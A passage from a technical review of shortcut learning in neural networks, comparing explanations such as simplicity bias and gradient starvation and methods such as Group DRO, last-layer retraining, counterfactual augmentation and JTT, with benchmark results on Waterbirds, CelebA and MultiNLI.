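In the worked example, the spurious feature has an advantage because its numbers are larger. In photographs, it's less obvious what gives a background an advantage over a bird. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) propose that the advantage is simplicity. They call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

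One experiment used pictures made of two parts, a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either part could identify the class, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Yet four standard networks trained on the combined pictures used only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs did not affect their answers, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

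A second experiment is closer to Waterbirds because its simple feature was less reliable. That feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while several seven-band features predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on these data scored about 95% on test examples and about 50% when Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple feature, so they had ignored the seven-band features. The same networks could have used them, since they reached 100% without the simple feature. With the simple feature present, the networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, more than that feature alone allows, which suggests that they had memorised many of the exceptions.

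Shah and colleagues call this tendency *simplicity bias*. Most of the direct evidence for it comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this reliance on artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues describe the claim that real spurious features are simpler than core ones as a hypothesis. For example, a single linear boundary may not be enough to separate images that contain a lake from images that don't.

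*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. Availability is broader than simplicity because it also depends on factors such as size. The paper compares each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data, so that only reliance on a feature beyond what the data justify counts as bias. Deep networks were biased towards available features, preferring a sufficiently available feature to a more predictive one, and adding layers increased this bias.

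They also trained networks on pictures sampled from Waterbirds, with the bird predicting the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised that accuracy. These experiments are better evidence about photographs than the artificial datasets because they change the suspected causes directly. They indicate that the background has an advantage partly because it covers more of the picture than the bird and has distinctive colours.

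Their theory is less informative than these experiments. They prove that a two-layer network with a common type of nonlinear unit favours the more available of two equally predictive features, while a linear network doesn't. The proof approximates the network with a simpler mathematical object, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure. The proof establishes the direction of the bias but not that it is large.

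### Gradient starvation

An easy feature also slows the learning of other features. In the worked example with r = 0.1, the core weight grows by 0.5r in the first step but by only about 0.07r per step after 100 steps. By then the spurious feature has given the ordinary examples high margins, so they contribute little to the update of any weight, including the core one.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it formally. Let z_j be the strength of the network's response to feature j at the end of training, and s_i the strength of feature i in the data. Feature i starves feature j if

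dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if making i stronger leaves j less well learned. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when training couples them. The proof covers very wide networks, whose behaviour is nearly linear in their parameters. Its "features" are mathematical directions that need not correspond to anything a person would name. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this sense mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem can't show which of the two is responsible.

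To test the mechanism, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the strong feature from driving the margins higher. In CelebA, where blond men make up 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures, standard training reached 40.4% accuracy in the worst group. The penalty raised this to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. As the theory predicts, the same pictures and labels contained enough information for a model to do much better on the worst group. But this version of the penalty had four settings that they tuned separately, so some of the gain may come from the tuning.

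Their test on coloured digits is weaker evidence of starvation because colour predicts the label better than shape in those data, which is enough to explain a preference for colour. The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on test data with the colours reversed, but they had used the same test data to choose the settings.

### Where the accounts conflict

In all of these accounts, an easy feature predicts the label correctly for most examples, and the few exceptions aren't enough to make the model use the core feature. The accounts differ on what happens to those exceptions and on which models are at risk of relying on the easy feature.

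Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, whereas Puli and colleagues built a linear model that failed badly. Differences between their datasets explain most of the disagreement. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise exceptions. Their core feature was also right only 90% of the time, so no linear model could fit every example. In that case, logistic regression has a single best solution, and making a feature larger only makes its weight smaller. Puli and colleagues' data had a core feature that was always right, and plenty of noise.

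Researchers also disagree about margins. Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for the misleading feature to the tendency towards the maximum margin, while Shah and colleagues criticize networks for learning small margins when they could combine several features to get large ones. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, these margins are in different places. A network can have the largest possible margin in its internal representation and still have a small one in the input, so that a slight change to the picture changes the answer.

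It is also unclear whether the network fails to learn the core feature or learns it and gives it too little weight. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the complex features completely. On more natural data, however, retraining only a network's last layer often recovers much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the network had learned the core feature but underused it. Some of the disagreement may be about terminology, since *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

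The average accuracies on Waterbirds showed that relying on a spurious feature can help a model while conditions stay the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that this can also happen in regression.

### Larger and pre-trained models

Most of these experiments used small networks, often trained from scratch. Developers now usually start from a model pre-trained on a large general collection of text or pictures, which might make core features easier to extract. But in the Waterbirds experiments of Hermann and colleagues, networks pre-trained on ImageNet also relied on the background.

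*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares language models of different sizes. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and training pairs that share many words usually have the label "follows". In a similar task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Two test sets, HANS and PAWS, contain pairs for which shared words are a poor guide. The last column of the table shows results for a modified training method that blends the internal representations of ordinary examples with those of exceptions from the same class.

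| Model | HANS, standard training | PAWS, standard training | PAWS, modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 61.2% | 44.9% | 54.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 70.8% | 47.5% | 59.6% |
| BERT large | 73.8% | 42.9% | 59.4% |
| T5 large | 77.8% | 50.1% | 63.9% |
| T5-3B | 78.9% | 51.2% | 65.1% |

Larger models did better within each family, but the gains were uneven. GPT-2 gained 9.6 points on HANS, while T5 gained only 1.1 points on either test when it grew to 3 billion parameters. On PAWS, the largest model did about as well as random guessing between two answers. Modified training raised its score by 13.9 points, so lack of capacity can't explain the whole failure. The scores don't measure how much of the improvement with size comes from relying less on shared words and how much comes from greater general ability.

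All of these models date from 2020 or earlier and are small by the standards of 2026, so the trend may not hold for current ones. People also often give current models instructions instead of training them on thousands of labelled examples, in which case there may be no new labels to learn a shortcut from. The problem can still arise when people train a large model on labels. This includes reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers.

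## Supervision given example by example

Retraining a network's last layer works only with examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Somebody has to find or make such examples. Alternatively, annotators can mark the part of each example that the model should ignore. These kinds of supervision differ in whether the annotator has to know the spurious feature in advance and whether the data must already contain enough exceptions to the correlation, and both differences affect how much work the supervision takes.

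### Group labels and the worst group

If every training picture has a group label, a developer can train for the worst group instead of the average. Group DRO (short for group distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, chooses the parameters θ that minimise

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. The group labels enter only through this loss, so the finished model doesn't need them to classify a new picture.

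Always training on whichever group is worst at the moment would be unstable. The algorithm instead gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, each with equal probability, then pick an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
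4. Move θ a little in the direction that reduces ℓ, with a step proportional to q_g.

The table shows an example of this for Waterbirds, with invented losses. To keep the example short, each round includes all four groups, the losses stay the same, and η_q is 0.5, which is large.

| Group | Loss | Share of the average in standard training | Starting weight | Weight after one round | After two rounds |
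|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.730 | 0.25 | 0.177 | 0.115 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.038 | 0.25 | 0.252 | 0.231 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.514 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.140 |

After one round, each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 130 times as much as a landbird on land. In real training, the loss on these waterbirds would then fall, and the weights of the other groups would begin to rise relative to theirs.

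Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Their method takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

The new objective, Group DRO, achieved little by itself. Like reweighting, it loses most of its effect once a network fits every training picture, because all the group losses are then close to zero. With ordinary settings, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training, and on CelebA both methods reached 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped the network from fitting the training data completely, Group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

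Even then, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Because small groups generalise worse, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

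A simpler use of the same labels is to sample all groups equally often. After tuning, this reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, fairly close to Group DRO's 91.4%. It failed on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to occur with the label "contradiction". Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, slightly below standard training, compared with 77.7% for Group DRO. Groups differ in how hard they are to fit, and fixed sampling rates can't adjust to that during training.

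### What group labels presuppose

Labelling groups requires knowledge of the spurious feature, but that knowledge can be approximate. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender, the actual spurious feature, with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes such as "eyeglasses". Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct attribute and 37.8% for standard training.

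The labels in these experiments took almost no work to obtain. The makers of Waterbirds chose each image's background, and CelebA already included gender labels. For MultiNLI, a search for four words (nobody, no, never and nothing) assigned all 206,175 training pairs to their groups. A single rule can replace the annotation of individual examples when a program can detect the spurious feature that easily, but no rule that simple can find the lakes in a folder of photographs.

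The training set also has to contain examples of the rare groups. If every waterbird in it were on water, their group label would only repeat their class label, and the largest loss over the groups would not measure how the model does on waterbirds on land. Having several spurious features makes missing groups more likely, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. The lipstick experiment had 64 groups. A second spurious feature in Waterbirds would divide the 56 waterbirds on land between two groups.

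### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, need far fewer group labels. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), begins with standard training on all the data. The last layer of the resulting network is a simple linear classifier that works on numbers computed by the earlier layers, 2,048 of them per picture in the network used for Waterbirds. DFR throws this layer away and fits a new one on a small balanced set, with equally many examples from each group:

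minimise Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·zᵢ)) + λ Σ |wⱼ|,

where zᵢ holds the 2,048 numbers for picture i, yᵢ is +1 or −1, and w holds the new weights. The λ term drives many of the weights to exactly zero. This helps because there are more weights than pictures: without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. DFR repeats the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights.

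The next table gives worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments in which mentions of religious, ethnic and other groups correlate with the label "toxic".

| Dataset | Training examples | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
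| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. DFR needs these labels only for a separate validation set, which most other methods also use to choose their settings. Like Group DRO, DFR lowered average accuracy, in its case from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

These results bear on whether a network fails to learn the core feature or learns it but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the correlation had no exceptions. It scored 38.4% in the worst group on ordinary test pictures. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. So the network could recognise the birds, but the background had outweighed them in its predictions.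 Its output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always work. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image shows a digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, a new last layer trained on the original network's features did about as well as one trained on features from a network that had seen only digits, which reached 61.4% accuracy. The original network had apparently learned very little about vehicles. When the digit predicted the label 99% or 95% of the time, the network had learned vehicle features that a new last layer could use.

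Retraining only the last layer also had a limited effect on the preference for texture over shape. When an object's texture and shape conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the entire network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### How few group labels are enough

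DFR is the best counterexample to Lee and colleagues' claim that instance-level methods need annotation on the scale of the training data. Each retraining on Waterbirds used about 500 pictures, roughly a tenth of what Group DRO needed, and did slightly better than Group DRO.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reached 90.2% with an even smaller balanced set taken from the training data, where the smallest group has 56 pictures and so limits the set to 4 × 56 = 224. A simpler baseline, which trains the whole network on only a balanced subset of the training data, reached 89.1%. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network on the balanced validation pictures alone gave 89.3%, so the 4,795 skewed training pictures contributed less than four points to DFR's result.

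Each retraining uses 500 pictures, but somebody has to look at more than that, because the ten balanced subsets come from a validation set of about 1,200 pictures, all with group labels. This set also has an unusually high share of rare examples, since half of each class is on each background. A balanced subset of 500 contains about 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training data.

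Annotators must check many pictures to find the rare examples in skewed data. About one waterbird in twenty in the training set is on land, so they would have to check the backgrounds of about 2,500 waterbirds to find 125. Finding 125 landbirds on water would take about as many checks, bringing the total to about 5,000 pictures, more than the training set contains. Finding 56 of each, as in the smaller version, would take about 2,200 checks. A few hundred labels are therefore enough when rare examples are easy to find or make, but otherwise the work is closer to what Lee and colleagues describe.

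The small numbers of examples depend on pre-training. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network from scratch, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has enough pictures to make pre-training unnecessary, DFR reached 85.0% without it. Some tasks also involve larger numbers of examples. In MultiNLI, the smallest of the six validation groups has 613 examples, so each balanced subset has 3,678, and DFR still did worse than Group DRO.

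Accuracy also depends on when the network sees the rare examples. On CelebA, DFR reached only 80.7% when it retrained the last layer on pictures the network had already seen. A network's features for pictures it has memorised differ from its features for new ones, so the new layer learns from unrepresentative features. When Kirichenko and colleagues saved the blond men for retraining the last layer, accuracy rose to 89.0% with the same labels. On Waterbirds this made no real difference.

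### Making balanced data

If the rare examples are hard to find, people can make them. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the backgrounds in Waterbirds until bird and background matched in only half of the training pictures, which meant altering roughly 45% of them. Standard training on the altered pictures reached 91.9% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 73.8% on the original mixture. This was as good as Group DRO, but didn't require a special objective or group labels during training.

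To cut a bird out of a photograph and paste it onto another background, a person needs the bird's outline, which the original bird collection happened to include. They also need to know that the background misleads the model.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, avoided that requirement for text. They asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. In one example, a scene goes from "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Whatever the editor leaves unchanged then appears once with each label. Suppose that 80 of 100 reviews of horror films are negative. The 100 rewritten versions are still about horror films, but 80 of them are positive. Half of the 200 reviews are now positive and half negative, so the genre no longer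 predicts the label.

The editors only need to know what makes a review positive, not that genre was misleading. The method also doesn't need rare examples in the original data, because each edit creates one.

Kaushik and colleagues collected 1,707 rewritten reviews for training, each of which took a worker several minutes. They tested a small recurrent network on original and rewritten reviews:

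| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Spurious features explain only part of the drop to 55.7%. A rewritten review keeps most of its old words, including many that express an opinion, so a weak model would struggle with it even without relying on spurious features. In the second row, a model trained only on rewritten reviews does badly on original ones, which suggests that the editors' habits introduce misleading cues of their own. Training on both kinds works best, though part of the gain on original reviews may come from having twice as many examples.

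The editing also removed a known shortcut in a task where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network given only the second sentence of each pair was right on 69% of the original pairs, because the people who wrote those sentences followed recognisable patterns. When such a network was trained on the original pairs together with 6,664 edited ones, about four for each original, it did little better than guessing.

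A text seldom has one obvious minimal edit. When two people rewrote the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that small edits are too simplistic. They used a language model to write freer versions with the opposite sentiment, and in some settings these were more useful for training than the versions written by people.

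### Generated pictures and a teacher

People can't easily repaint a photograph so that its label changes, but an image generator can try. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, built a method on this, called counterfactual knowledge distillation. It starts with a trained classifier and repeats the following steps:

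1. For a picture x with label y, choose a different label as the target.
2. Let the generator alter x, as little as possible, until the classifier's answer changes to the target.
3. Show the original and the altered picture to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the altered picture to the training data with its old label y.
5. After going through the data, retrain the classifier.

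Suppose a classifier should recognise smiles but relies on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The generator can change the classifier's answer by making the tag fainter. Even without knowing about the tag, the teacher can see that the person is still smiling. The picture then goes into the training data as a smiling face with a faint tag, which is the kind of example that was missing.

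Bender and colleagues tested this on small datasets with strong spurious correlations. One contains 1,507 microscope images of rat egg follicles, which the classifier has to sort into two stages of growth. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a rule based on size alone is right for 82% of the images. The other datasets each had 1,000 training images. The scores below are averages over the groups.

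| Task | Original model | Group DRO | DFR | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smile, with copyright tag | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

DFR's low scores on the first two tasks support one of Bender and colleagues' objections to group labels, that a handful of rare examples can't represent the variety within a group, however much weight they get. The generator can produce many rare examples, and the method works even when the original data contain none. Its advantage over DFR shrinks with better features, though. On the tissue images, the method led by 6.8 points with a network trained from scratch and by 1.6 points with a large pre-trained model for such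 images.

The comparison doesn't show that the method needs less supervision. Bender and colleagues say the method was at a disadvantage because the competing methods received perfect group labels. But the teacher in most of these experiments was another classifier, trained on a larger dataset without the artificial spurious correlation, and a developer who had that dataset could train on it directly. People acted as teachers only in the squares experiments, with a weaker correlation. They improved the model, while a teacher that answered at random ruined it, so the benefit depends on the teacher's judgement. Bender and colleagues concede that human teachers, who have to judge one pair of pictures at a time, become impractical when a task needs thousands of verdicts.

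The scores are also averages over groups, so they can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low. A model that scores 100% on three groups and 16% on the fourth averages 79%. And the method depends heavily on its generator. With three other generators, it did no better than the original model on the tissue images, and with two of those it did worse.

### Marked regions

A developer can also leave the examples as they are and mark the parts that should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for using the marked parts. Let A_nd be 1 if an annotator has marked input d (a pixel, say) as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

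−Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²,

where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the model's probability for that class. The first term rewards right answers and the last keeps the parameters small. The middle term measures how much the output would change if a marked pixel changed slightly, and penalises any such sensitivity.

The two-feature model from the discussion of training, with output f = w_c·c + w_s·s, shows what this does. If annotators mark the spurious feature s in every example, the penalty on each example works out as

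λ₁ w_s² tanh²(f/2).

The penalty is zero when the model is undecided (f = 0) and approaches λ₁w_s² as the model becomes confident. The model can therefore become confident without increasing the penalty only by relying on the core feature c.

Marking the irrelevant parts of each example works even when the data contain no exceptions to the misleading correlation. Ross and colleagues made images of 5 by 5 pixels that could all be classified correctly by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Standard training always produced a network that used the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network use the top-row rule instead. Group labels could not have done this, because the two rules gave the same class for every image.

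The switch took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the data. When Ross and colleagues included marked pictures in every small training batch, 50 were enough. Here too, instance-level supervision needed far fewer annotations than there were training examples, though the task was extremely simple.

Ross and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require an expert to mark examples. They train a model, use a program to mark the pixels that most affect its output, train a second model that avoids those pixels, and repeat until accuracy collapses. An expert then only has to choose the model that relies on sensible evidence. On the tiny pictures, this method found both rules.

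Marks on individual pictures are most useful when the spurious feature changes position from picture to picture. In another test, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a randomly chosen corner of pictures of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. A fixed region would have to include all four corners to cover the square in every picture, even though three of them are irrelevant each time. Accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% in the test for ordinary digits. They report that the penalty overcomes the problem.

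Even when the marks are right, the penalty limits only the effect of very small changes to the marked pixels. A network can still respond to a large change, such as replacing a forest with a lake.

A more basic difficulty arises when the spurious feature has no location. Suppose that one hospital's scanner gives its images a slight colour cast, which adds the same amount t to every pixel. By the chain rule, the model's sensitivity to the cast is the sum of its sensitivities to the individual pixels:

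∂f/∂t = Σ_d ∂f/∂x_d.

For the model to ignore the cast, only this sum has to be zero, not each term. A detector that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, for example, responds strongly to edges and not at all to the cast. But an annotator can only mark particular pixels as irrelevant. Because the cast affects every pixel, the annotator would have to mark the whole image, and the penalty would then suppress the evidence of disease along with the colour.

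Follicle size presents the same problem, because the pixels that show it also show the follicle's layers of cells. Bender and colleagues note that methods based on highlighting parts of an image can miss a model's reliance on scale, position or colour, and can't highlight something absent. A penalty on the sum itself would deal with the colour cast. The penalty would be the same for every image, so it would require knowing about the cast but not marking any images.

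## Methods that use no labels for the spurious feature

Several methods reach good worst-group accuracy without group labels on the training examples, which seems to contradict the claim that correcting a model takes extra supervision. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compiles worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA. Standard training reaches 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA. Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains on only the images and their class labels, reaches 83.8% and 81.5%. Group DRO, which also trains on a group label for every image, reaches 89.9% and 88.9%.

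### Learning from a first model's mistakes

JTT has three steps:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but only for a few passes through the data.
2. Collect the set E of training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a new model, counting each example in E λ times.

Suppose the first model on Waterbirds follows the background rule exactly. Its error set E then contains the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. With λ = 19, each of these pictures counts 19 times, so the landbirds on water count as 3,496 pictures, compared with 3,498 landbirds on land. The waterbirds on land count as 1,064, compared with 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background no longer predicts the label, even though no one has labelled the backgrounds.

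This method works only if the first model stops training early. A network that trains long enough classifies all 4,795 pictures correctly, which leaves E, the set of misclassified pictures, empty. One that stops too early misclassifies many pictures for reasons unrelated to the background.

Learning from failure (LfF) also uses two models, but it grades the mistakes. The higher an example's loss under the first model, the more it counts in training the second. LfF also makes the first model more biased on purpose, by means of the generalised cross-entropy loss

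(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The exceptions therefore have little chance to correct the first model.

Environment inference (EIIL) uses a first model to sort the training data into artificial environments, then applies invariant risk minimization to them. In the coloured-digits example, where shape is the stable feature, if the first model relies on colour, EIIL creates one environment where colour always matches the label and another where it never does. Shape matches the label in 75% of the examples in both, so the procedure keeps shape and rejects colour.

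Instead of using group labels, all three methods assume that the first model relies on the spurious feature. This is often true, since spurious features are often easier to learn.

Diversify-and-disambiguate (DivDis) trains several classifiers on top of one shared network and forces them to differ from each other. Someone then picks one of them with the help of a few new examples (described in Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024, *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*). If one classifier uses the bird and another uses the background, a single labelled picture of a waterbird on land could show which is which. Real classifiers make other errors too, so it would take a few more pictures.

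DivDis can work even if the easy feature is the right one, but one of its classifiers must have found the core feature, and the classifiers must disagree on some pictures. If the bird matches the background in every available picture, no number of labels will distinguish a classifier that uses the bird from one that uses the background.

### When the first model is right

Lin and colleagues used their two versions of the coloured digits to test what happens when the first model relies on the core feature. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

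| Method | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Standard training on the stable feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization, known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

When shape is stable, EIIL does slightly better than invariant risk minimization, despite having to infer the environments. When colour is stable, it scores 62 points lower than standard training. EIIL's first model relies on colour in both cases because colour predicts the label better, and EIIL then discards whatever that model relies on. Someone who thought the two datasets equally likely could expect 42.5% from EIIL and 47.3% from standard training. These results illustrate Lin and colleagues' theorem that pooled examples and labels can't identify the stable feature.

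LfF doesn't follow this pattern. It scored about as well as standard training on both datasets, so it seems to have kept relying on colour even where colour was spurious. Its assumption held in that case, so meeting the assumption is evidently not enough to make the method work.

A digit whose label follows its colour is an artificial case, but the assumption can also fail in a milder way, when the first model makes mistakes for several reasons at once. Mitchell and colleagues reproduce a benchmark in which other researchers trained networks on Waterbirds from scratch. Worst-group accuracy was 23.5% with standard training, 15.7% with JTT and 45.5% with EIIL. Random guessing would give 50% in every group, and EIIL's average accuracy was only 51.1%, so it had learned almost nothing about either birds or backgrounds.

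These methods also have trouble when a dataset has two spurious features. In UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, are correlated with the label. Worst-group accuracy was 28.4% for standard training, 34.0% for LfF, 50.6% for EIIL and 55.8% for JTT, compared with 75.2% for Group DRO. If the first model relies mainly on the background, its mistakes are mostly pictures with a misleading background. Giving these pictures more weight does nothing to stop the new model from relying on the nearby object.

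Mitchell and colleagues' own method, UnLearning from Experience (ULE), trains two models side by side and pushes one to have the opposite sensitivities to the other. When they tested it on ordinary handwritten digits, with no misleading cue added, accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%, so a first model that relies on the right feature doesn't always do as much damage as it did with EIIL. However, many cues can identify a digit, whereas Lin and colleagues' data had only one good cue.

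### Group labels in the validation set

JTT requires choosing a value for λ and when to stop training the first model. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so that set needs group labels. Mitchell and colleagues say that JTT, LfF, EIIL, Group DRO and their own method, ULE, are all tuned this way. Yet in their tables they mark the rival methods as using group labels and leave ULE unmarked, and they state at one point that ULE uses no group labels "in training or validation".

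Average validation accuracy is a poor substitute. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training pictures. If the validation set has a similar share, a model could misclassify every one of them and lose less than a point. Arefin and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy on CelebA with and without group labels for validation:

| Method | With validation group labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 81.5% | 40.6% |
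| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| DivDis | not given | 55.0% |
| CoBalT, tuned by average accuracy | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| CoBalT, tuned by inferred groups | 88.0% | 89.2% |

Without these labels, JTT and LfF do worse than standard training, which scores 47.7%. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because Arefin and colleagues took the scores for JTT, LfF and DivDis from an earlier paper instead of running the methods themselves. JTT's average accuracy is also almost the same in both cases, 88.1% and 88.0%. Tuning for average accuracy should have brought it closer to the 94.9% of standard training, which suggests that the search covered few hyperparameter settings.

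### Balancing discovered concepts

CoBalT, the method of Arefin and colleagues, doesn't use a first classifier's mistakes. A network trained without any labels divides each picture into a few regions, such as a wing or a stretch of water, and assigns each region to the most similar entry in a learned list of concepts. To choose a training example for the classifier, CoBalT picks a concept at random, then a class within that concept, then a picture of that class. The probability of picking class y within concept c is

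p(c, y) = n(c, y)^(−λ) / Σ n(c, y′)^(−λ),

where n(c, y) is the number of pictures of class y that show concept c, and the sum runs over the classes y′. Here λ controls how strongly CoBalT favours rare combinations, and its default is 1.

Suppose one concept corresponds exactly to the water backgrounds in Waterbirds, which have 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds. Landbirds are only 15% of this concept's pictures, but with λ = 1 they make up 85% of the draws from it. The formula therefore reverses the correlation within the concept, although Arefin and colleagues describe the aim as balance. Draws from other concepts, such as parts of a bird, add pictures of birds on their usual backgrounds, so the final mixture may be closer to even.

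CoBalT can also do without group labels in validation. It treats each combination of class and discovered concept as a group and tunes for the worst group. This gave 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, about as good as Group DRO. Of these results, this is the best evidence for the objection, because it uses no group labels at any stage.

When Arefin and colleagues tuned CoBalT by average validation accuracy instead, it reached 90.6% on Waterbirds, the same as with human group labels, but fell to 81.1% on CelebA. This is probably because the Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Average accuracy on that set already rewards models that ignore the background, so the people who balanced it supplied the information that group labels would otherwise provide.

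CoBalT assumes that different concepts occupy different regions of the image. Arefin and colleagues suggest that this is why it helps less with faces and with coloured digits, whose colour and shape occupy the same pixels. It would presumably also work less well with a colour cast.

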